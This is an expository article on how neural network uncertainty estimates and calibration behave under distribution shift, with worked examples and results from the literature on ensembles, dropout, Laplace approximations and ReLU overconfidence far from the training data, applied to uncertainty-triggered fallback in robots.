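# How neural network uncertainty estimates lose calibration under distribution shift

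## Calibration, distribution shift and uncertainty-triggered fallback

Uncertainty-triggered fallback is a safety mechanism for robots controlled by neural networks. A network trained on demonstrations or in simulation, called the learned policy, chooses the robot's actions. With each action, the system computes an estimate of the network's uncertainty. When this estimate passes a set value, the trigger threshold, a fallback controller takes over. This controller is a simpler or more cautious routine that might stop the robot or keep it walking with fewer sensors. Whether the fallback triggers when it should depends on how the uncertainty estimate behaves in conditions unlike those in the training data.

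*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, jump gaps and climb platforms using one forward-facing depth camera. Part of the network condenses the depth images into a short list of terrain features and predicts a variance for each. A small gate network takes the variances, the features and the robot's own body readings and outputs a score between 0 and 1. When the score drops below 0.5, the system sets the camera features to zero and the robot walks on joint and body sensing alone. The system restores the camera features only when the score reaches 0.8, which keeps it from switching rapidly back and forth. The fallback is a second mode of the same network, learned by training with the terrain features masked at random.

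Other systems keep a separate controller in reserve. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent for electricity grids that hands control to a conventional optimisation routine when its uncertainty reaches a threshold fitted on held-out data. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a given fallback policy could still keep a humanoid robot from falling, and they treat every region of high uncertainty as unrecoverable. The fallback can also be dangerous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers a drone that might make an emergency landing in trees or on a road, and *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) raises the same concern about busy roads.

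An uncertainty-triggered fallback takes over when the uncertainty score $u(x)$ at input $x$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, that is, when $u(x) \ge \tau$. This works only if $u$ rises when the policy becomes unreliable. If the policy goes wrong while $u$ stays low, the fallback never starts and the robot carries out the wrong action. If $u$ rises for harmless reasons, the fallback starts unnecessarily, for example by landing a drone that could have kept flying. Ordinary test data provide little evidence about the first kind of failure, because they resemble the training data and the policy mostly works on them.

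### Calibration

A classifier, meaning a network that sorts inputs into classes, outputs a probability for each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right the network is overconfident; if 90 are right it is underconfident.

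The probability in this definition is taken over a particular population of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on the data as well as the network. With the same weights, a network can be calibrated on daytime images and badly overconfident on nighttime ones. Calibration is also a property of groups of predictions, so it cannot guarantee that any single prediction is reliable, even though a robot has to make decisions one moment at a time.

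Robot policies mostly output continuous quantities such as joint angles, for which "right" and "wrong" are too coarse. The network then has to state a distribution, and calibration becomes a matter of intervals: the true value should fall inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, put it formally. Let $F_t$ be the cumulative distribution that the network states for case $t$, so that $F_t^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which it places probability $p$. The network is calibrated if

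$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\} \to p \quad \text{for every } p$$

as the number of cases $T$ grows.

Suppose a network predicts that an elbow joint should turn to 30 degrees, with a Gaussian standard deviation of 2 degrees. Its 90% interval runs from about 26.7 to 33.3 degrees. Over many such predictions, 90% of the true values should fall inside their intervals. If only 60% do, the network is overconfident. For a policy that imitates a person, the true value is whatever the demonstrator did at that moment. This complicates the test slightly, because two competent demonstrators may move differently.

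Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty score never varies, so a fallback triggered by that score would activate on every input or on none. Forecasts also need what Kuleshov and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that the intervals are as narrow, or the probabilities as close to zero and one, as the data allow.

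### Scoring a set of predictions

No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.83 confidence to check the definition directly, so researchers group predictions into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin $B_m$ and weights the gap by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

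Guo and colleagues use 15 bins. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, here for 100 invented predictions by a ten-class classifier:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

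The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.115. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. The signed calibration error, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions, is 0.735 − 0.640 = 0.095, so the classifier is overconfident overall, although it is underconfident in the lowest bin. The most obvious weakness of ECE is that a classifier that outputs only the class frequencies for every input gets a perfect score of zero.

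The Brier score avoids that problem. For one prediction over $K$ classes it is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - t_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the stated probability of class $k$, and $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.047 if the first class is true and 0.447 if the third is. Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that it splits into three terms: a reliability term that measures calibration, minus a resolution term that rewards telling cases apart, plus a term for how varied the labels are to begin with. Conventions differ between papers and even within them. With the factor $1/K$ the score cannot exceed $2/K$, which is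 0.2 for ten classes, yet Ovadia and colleagues list values well above 0.2 for a ten-class dataset, so their tables must leave the factor out.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability the network gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

NLL is also a proper scoring rule. For the prediction above, it is 0.36 if the first class is true and 2.30 if the third is. If the network had given the true class a probability of 0.001, NLL would be 6.91, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate NLL, whereas each mistake's contribution to the Brier score is bounded.

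NLL carries over to continuous outputs. If the network states a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the cost of a true value $y$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If a prediction misses by 3, the loss is 4.5 with a stated $\sigma$ of 1, 1.6 with $\sigma = 3$, and 2.35 with $\sigma = 10$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the miss, so a network trained on it learns roughly how large its errors are on inputs like the training inputs. Wang and colleagues train their robot's variance output with the same loss. The loss does not determine the variance at inputs that never occurred in training.

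### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the inputs or labels a model encounters in use. Ovadia and colleagues separate two cases, which need different tests. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so researchers can still compute accuracy, ECE and the Brier score as the blur gets stronger. In benchmarks, the strength of such a distortion is called corruption severity and is usually rated from 1 to 5.

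A wholly out-of-distribution input comes from a source that the training data did not cover, and it may have no correct label among the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues test classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy and calibration are meaningless for these photographs, so one can only check whether confidence falls or whether entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, rises.

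A warehouse arm that sorts a dozen known parts faces covariate shift when a lamp fails, and a wholly out-of-distribution input when somebody leaves a coffee cup in the bin. The network may still identify parts correctly in the dimmer light, so handing over control could waste time unnecessarily, but it has no correct answer available for the cup. The distinction is less clear for continuous actions, because some correct motion nearly always exists. For example, if something covers a legged robot's camera lens, there is still a safe foothold, but the image no longer shows it.

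Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. A fallback trigger for unfamiliar conditions should be based on epistemic uncertainty. For example, if demonstrators walked around a pillar on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, a policy trained on their demonstrations will have high aleatoric uncertainty about which way to go, but that is no reason to stop the robot.

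Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Wang and colleagues describe their predicted variance as a proxy for epistemic unreliability of the camera, but a variance learned in this way usually represents aleatoric noise. In one of their plots, the variance rises while the robot is in mid-air over a gap because the edge of the gap has left the camera's view, although nothing is wrong with the images. More training data would not make the edge visible. This may not matter much for their purpose, since a camera that cannot see the edge is of limited use whatever the reason, but it means that a high variance does not prove the input is unfamiliar.

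### How the standard methods produce an estimate

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the weights. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty consider many settings that fit the training data and ask how much their predictions differ. The Bayesian form of the idea starts from a prior distribution over the weights $\theta$ and updates it with the data $\mathcal{D}$ to get the posterior,

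$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta},$$

and then averages the network's predictions over it. A network that works this way is a Bayesian neural network. The integral has one dimension for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) finds the posterior's peak under a Gaussian prior. This peak is the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate, and it carries no information about how wide the posterior is.

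A deep ensemble does without the posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different random order, and average their predicted probabilities. Every network sees the full dataset. Giving each one its own random resample, a common trick with decision trees, made results worse, and such a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. For continuous outputs, member $m$ states a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the mixture is

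$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

with $\mu_*$ the average of the means. The first term is the average noise the members predict, and the second is their disagreement, which serves as the epistemic part. Three members with means 10, 12 and 14 and a variance of 1 each give 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. They can train and run in parallel, if the hardware is there.

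Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on after training and run the same input through the network $T$ times, each time with different units off. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. They derive the procedure as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that places a distribution over functions. For continuous outputs, the total variance also includes a constant set by the weight decay, the dropout rate and the amount of data, so only the spread depends on the input. The method adds no computation to training and works with an existing network trained with dropout, but each prediction requires $T$ passes. Ovadia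 and colleagues drew 128 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With that many samples per action, a controller that acts 50 times a second, as the walking policy of Wang and colleagues does, would need 6,400 passes a second. Running the passes in parallel limits the delay but does not reduce the total computation.

Variational inference learns the distribution over weights during training. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has a mean and a standard deviation in place of a single value. Each training step draws a random set of weights from these distributions, measures the loss, and adjusts the means and standard deviations by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is

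$$\text{KL}\bigl[q(\mathbf{w}) \,\|\, P(\mathbf{w})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution, $P(\mathbf{w})$ the prior, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The second term pulls $q$ towards weights that fit the data. The first pulls it back towards the prior and stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. The number of parameters doubles, and prediction again means averaging over several draws. Training is also more delicate. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation, a standard stabilising layer, and could make only some of the layers probabilistic; on ImageNet they found the method difficult to get working at all.

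The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. It fits a Gaussian to the posterior, centred at the MAP estimate, with covariance

$$\Sigma = \bigl(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}})\bigr)^{-1},$$

the inverse of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. Where the loss rises steeply around the peak, the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow; where the loss is flat, many settings fit about equally well and it is wide. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), MacKay made the first extensive study of the method in 1992. The obstacle since then has been size, because a network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain and approximating its Hessian by products of smaller matrices. In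 their timings this added a negligible amount to the cost of the plain network, while ensembles and variational inference cost between two and five times as much. Since the fitting happens afterwards, it works on a downloaded model, and *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies it to large pretrained networks that link images and text.

Temperature scaling needs the least computation of these methods and is the only one that does not represent epistemic uncertainty. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by a constant $T$. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give a confidence of 0.87, which falls to 0.67 with $T = 2$. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting $T$ by minimising NLL on held-out data takes a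 fraction of a second, and applying it adds one division per class at run time. The same $T$ applies to every input, including those unlike the training data.

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017 to correct the poor calibration they had found in modern neural networks. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. In the 2017 study, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with confidence well above accuracy. A five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%. Larger networks, batch normalisation and weak weight decay were all associated with worse calibration. The researchers suggested, without claiming to have proved causation, that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. Temperature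 scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that the training, held-out and test images all came from the same distribution.

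## Proofs about confidence far from the training data

Researchers have proved that, in one common family of networks, a single network becomes completely certain of its answer when an input lies very far from all the training data. They have also proved that averaging several networks, or placing a Gaussian distribution over the weights, can limit that certainty but does not always do so.

### Why a ReLU network becomes certain

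The proofs concern ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. While no unit switches, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Because the units have a finite number of on–off patterns, the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, with one affine function in each. Convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling all preserve this structure.

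Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an input $x$ outwards along a ray by multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. Every region is convex, so a straight line that has left a region cannot return to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. In that outer region, the logit of class $k$ is

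$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, call it $k^*$, pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)} \;\to\; 1.$$

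Suppose the logits of three classes along such a ray are $\alpha$, $0.5\alpha + 1$ and 0. At $\alpha = 1$ the network predicts the second class with confidence 0.55. By $\alpha = 10$ its prediction has switched to the first class with confidence 0.98, and at $\alpha = 20$ that confidence is 0.9999.

The theorem holds for almost any $x$. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output is constant.

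The distance needed to reach high confidence can be modest. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of uniform random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the outer regions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an experiment in which ReLU networks of fixed width learned $x^2$ on the interval from −3 to 3. More training points cut the error by almost a factor of ten, because the networks placed their breakpoints better, but the number of breakpoints barely changed. Beyond the last breakpoint, the network continues in a straight line. A line that leaves the curve at $x = 3$ with the correct slope of 6 reaches 27 at $x = 6$,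 where the true value is 36. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the more general point that infinitely many processes agree on any finite training range, to any tolerance, and differ arbitrarily outside it. No learning method can be right about all of them, so some error far from the data is unavoidable, but high confidence in the wrong answer comes from the network and can be avoided.

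### Temperature scaling and radial basis functions

Temperature scaling divides all the slopes by the same factor $T$, so the largest slope stays the largest and the margin still grows without limit. With $T = 2$, the three-class example above gives a confidence of 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.99 at $\alpha = 20$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 40$. This temperature roughly doubles the distance at which the network becomes certain. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions also fails, because these inputs have the highest confidence.

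A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves in the opposite way. It compares the input with stored training points $x_l$ and computes

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Each term shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from its training point. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and softmax gives all $K$ classes nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

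$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 from a distance of 2.64 onwards.

The difference arises because a ReLU unit measures how far an input lies beyond a plane, which can increase without limit, whereas an RBF unit measures how close the input is to a known example. Hein and colleagues described obtaining the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. Other researchers have since developed distance-aware layers to try to bring distance back into deep networks.

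### Consequences for ensembles and dropout

The theorem is about a single network, but it determines what a deep ensemble does far along a ray. Each of the $M$ members has its own outer region and its own winning class $k_m$. The exceptional directions of one member have probability zero, and this remains true when one combines the exceptions of finitely many members. For almost any $x$, then, every member's confidence in its own winning class tends to 1. The ensemble averages these probabilities, so its probability for class $k$ tends to

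$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\bar p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{\text{number of members with } k_m = k}{M}.$$

Far from the training data, the ensemble's confidence in its predicted class tends to the share of members that vote for that class. If four of five members agree, the confidence tends to 0.8, and if they split three, one and one, it tends to 0.6. If all five agree, it tends to 1, and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network. With five members and two classes, the limit is always at least 0.6.

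The theorem does not establish how often the members agree. If five members of a two-class ensemble picked their winning classes at random, they would all agree in one direction out of sixteen. Real members learn from the same data, so they probably agree much more often, particularly in directions that lead straight out from a large cluster of one class. In a direction where all members agree, the entropy of the averaged prediction and the disagreement between members both tend to zero, so a fallback trigger based on either would detect no uncertainty.

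The same reasoning is more encouraging for continuous outputs. In the outer region, each member's predicted mean is a straight-line function of $\alpha$, so the spread of the means grows in proportion to the distance unless all the slopes are equal. If they differ, the spread then eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. For example, three members with slopes of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and zero intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.16 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.6 at $\alpha = 10$. This growth disappears if the policy squashes its outputs into a permitted range, as it might for joint angles, because all members can then reach the same limit.

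Monte Carlo dropout follows the same pattern. A dropout mask multiplies some units by zero, which is a linear operation, so the network under any one mask is still a ReLU network. Because there are finitely many masks, the averaged confidence in a class far along a ray tends to the share of masks under which the network predicts that class, with each mask weighted by its probability. If a robot draws 128 masks and the network predicts the same class under 120 of them, its confidence in that class tends to 0.94. The exceptions are masks that leave the output constant, for instance by switching off an entire layer, and so contribute the same probabilities at every distance. For a layer of 50 units and a dropout rate of one half, the chance of drawing a mask that switches off the whole layer is below one in a quadrillion. All masks share one set of weights, whereas ensemble members each have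 their own, so predictions may well be unanimous more often under dropout.

### Gaussian distributions over the weights

A Gaussian distribution over the weights always assigns some probability to the minority answer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use this to prove a limit on confidence for two-class problems. A two-class network needs only one logit, which the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. In the simplest version of their result, only the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the rest of the network supplies fixed features $\phi(x)$. The logit then has mean $m = \mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and a standard approximation gives the averaged confidence as

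$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

In the outer region the features grow in proportion to the distance $\delta$. The mean of the logit grows with them, and so does its standard deviation, so the fraction settles at a constant. If $m$ and $v$ are the values at $\delta = 1$ and the features have no constant part, the limit is $\sigma(|m|/\sqrt{\pi v/8})$. The following figures are for a logit with a mean of 2 at the data, first with no weight uncertainty and then with a variance of 1 or 4:

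| Distance $\delta$ | Single network | Variance 1 at the data | Variance 4 at the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.831 |

The Gaussian keeps the confidence below 1, but the confidence still rises with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, in networks without constant terms, the confidence approaches its limit from below once the ray is in its outer region. A robot using this estimate would be more confident at ten times the distance than at the data itself. A larger variance lowers the limit but also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs.

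Each random draw of the weights gives a ReLU network that becomes certain far from the training data, so the exact average of the draws' predictions tends to the probability that a draw favors the majority class. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, this is the probability that a Gaussian variable with that mean and variance is positive, which is 0.977. For a variance of 4, it is 0.841. The approximation gives slightly lower values for both limits.

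The guarantee can therefore fail when a system estimates the average from a few random draws. If 97.7% of draws favour one class, 20 independent draws have about a 63% chance of all favouring it, in which case the estimated confidence tends to 1. With 100 draws, the chance is about 10%. Kristiadi and colleagues use 20 draws for the versions that cover all layers and 100 for the last-layer version, wherever the closed-form approximation does not apply.

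The general bound in the theorem, which holds for every direction at once, is often too loose to be useful. It replaces the actual variance with the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the direction that the data pin down most tightly:

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\text{confidence} \le \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right).$$

With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 1$, the bound is 0.961. With $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it differs from 1 by about $10^{-14}$, a gap too small for any trigger threshold to use. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all the weights, but its derivation also treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the MAP estimate.

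In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, a last-layer Laplace approximation did considerably better than this worst case. On two-class problems, with noise images scaled up by a factor of 100, its mean confidence was between 51% and 68%, compared with 99% to 100% for the ordinary network and 96% to 100% with temperature scaling. But they chose the prior's width partly by looking for low confidence on noise images, so the test resembled the one used for tuning. The method also lowered confidence on familiar data. For the two-digit MNIST problem, mean confidence on ordinary test images fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is underconfident if the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, as is likely on that dataset.

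The paper has no proof for more than two classes, and its experiments with more classes gave mixed results. With noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, the last-layer method's mean confidence was 17% for the CIFAR-10 network and 6% for the CIFAR-100 network. For the MNIST network it was 99.9%, practically the same as without Bayesian treatment, even though the paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well at this distance. With a Laplace approximation over all layers, mean confidence on the same MNIST test was 56%.

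The choice of covariance therefore matters a lot. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, derives one from the geometry of the weights. This covariance has unit variance in directions where the weights can move without changing the predictions on the training data, and zero variance in all others. This resembles a full Bayesian treatment, in which weights that don't affect those predictions keep their prior distribution. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration for large models.

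Another remedy is to make the variance grow faster. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units, which lets the variance grow only with the square of the distance. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many more ReLU units spaced out from the origin. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The addition leaves the mean prediction unchanged and works on a Bayesian network that is already trained. They prove that the confidence then falls to $1/K$ far from the data, for any number of classes $K$.

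Suppose that, in the variance-1 example, this addition increases the variance by $0.1\delta^3$. The confidence rises from 0.84 at the data to a peak of about 0.93 at four times the distance, then falls to 0.72 at 100 times. Confidence can therefore grow at first without violating the eventual guarantee.

All these results measure distance from the origin, which is a reasonable substitute for distance from the data only if the data lie around the origin. Earlier work proved that heavily overparameterised networks, which the neural tangent kernel describes, extrapolate linearly at points far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that they extrapolate quadratically when the test point is near the origin and the training data are far from it.

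### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can lie between regions of training data, as when a legged robot trained on flat ground and steep slopes meets a moderate slope. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two common methods, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, can fail to raise uncertainty in such gaps. Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. The proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer and one continuous output.

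The argument for dropout is short. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the first layer is fixed, and only the output weights $w_i$ vary. They vary independently, so the variance of the output is a plain sum:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the affine input to unit $i$, and $b$ is the output's constant term. Each squared term is zero on one side of a plane and curves upwards on the other, which makes it a convex function. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function on a line segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.01 anywhere on the straight line between them.

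The bound is a little weaker for mean-field variational inference, which also varies the first layer. On certain segments, such as those through the origin, the variance at a point closer to the origin than both ends cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. In the same example, the variance at such a point is at most 0.02. The same bound applies to the diagonal Laplace approximation, which ignores correlations between weights. Neither result depends on the prior, the optimiser or the amount of training, because each bound holds for every distribution in its family. Correlated weights would add negative terms to the sum, so the bound might not hold for them.

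The limitation comes from the approximations. Foong and colleagues compared dropout and mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the true posterior, and with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width increases. On a dataset with two clusters, both references were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than near the data, while dropout and mean-field inference were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

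Deeper networks could in principle do better. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both methods can match any continuous mean and variance function arbitrarily closely, as long as dropout is not applied to the inputs. But when they trained networks with more layers, the standard deviation in the gap was still often about ten times too small. Even when they started mean-field training from weights that gave high uncertainty there, the uncertainty disappeared during training. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

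They also tested whether this matters for decisions, using a 14-dimensional dataset about naval propulsion plants. Each model started with five labelled examples and then chose 50 more, each time taking the one it was most uncertain about. With the Gaussian process, the test error was 0.04, against 0.12 when the examples were picked at random. With one hidden layer, the error was 0.94 against 0.15 for mean-field inference and 0.69 against 0.22 for dropout, so choosing by uncertainty was much worse than choosing at random. Mean-field inference had selected nothing from many of the clusters, including all those closest to the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty made almost no difference for either method.

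### Training the network to reject unfamiliar inputs

Hein and colleagues change how the network trains by adding noise images to each step and penalising confident predictions on them. In the stronger version of their method, an inner search first alters each noise image, within a set range, to make the network as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced mean confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Mean confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, it stayed at 76%. The theorem still applies because the network is still a ReLU network. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45 for CIFAR-10 and did not change for CIFAR-100.

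Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtain a guarantee from a single ordinary network by adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the last layer's features $G(x)$. The extra class uses the squares of these features with strictly positive weights:

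$$z_{K+1}(x) = w_{K+1}^\top G(x)^2 + b_{K+1}.$$

Along a ray, the features grow at most linearly with distance, and so does an ordinary logit. The extra logit grows quadratically and eventually exceeds it. For a ReLU network, the confidence in every original class therefore tends to zero in almost every direction. For networks of any kind, Rashid and colleagues prove the weaker result that no original class can reach a confidence of 1 in the limit.

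The distance at which the extra class becomes the most probable depends on training. For example, with one feature $g$, ordinary logits of $2g$ and 0, and an extra logit of $0.05g^2 - 3$, the extra class is the most probable only when $g$ exceeds about 41. At $g = 20$, the network's confidence in the first class is still within one part in a billion of 1. To reduce this distance, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images.

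The reported metric is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For noise scaled up by 10,000, this share was zero on all five datasets, compared with 99% to 100% for standard networks. On realistic unfamiliar images, the CIFAR-10 network with squared features accepted 6.0%, compared with 51.1% for a standard network. A network trained on the same unrelated images, with an extra class but no squared features, accepted 5.7%. The improvement on realistic images therefore seems to come from the additional training data, while the squared features provide the guarantee at extreme distances.

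### From infinite distance to ordinary shift

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be infinitely far from the training data. But when they clipped the scaled noise images to valid pixel values, standard networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Other robot inputs may move further from the training data. Many systems divide each reading by its standard deviation in training. If that was 0.01 radians for a joint's angle, pushing the joint 0.5 radians out of place gives an input 50 standard deviations from the mean.

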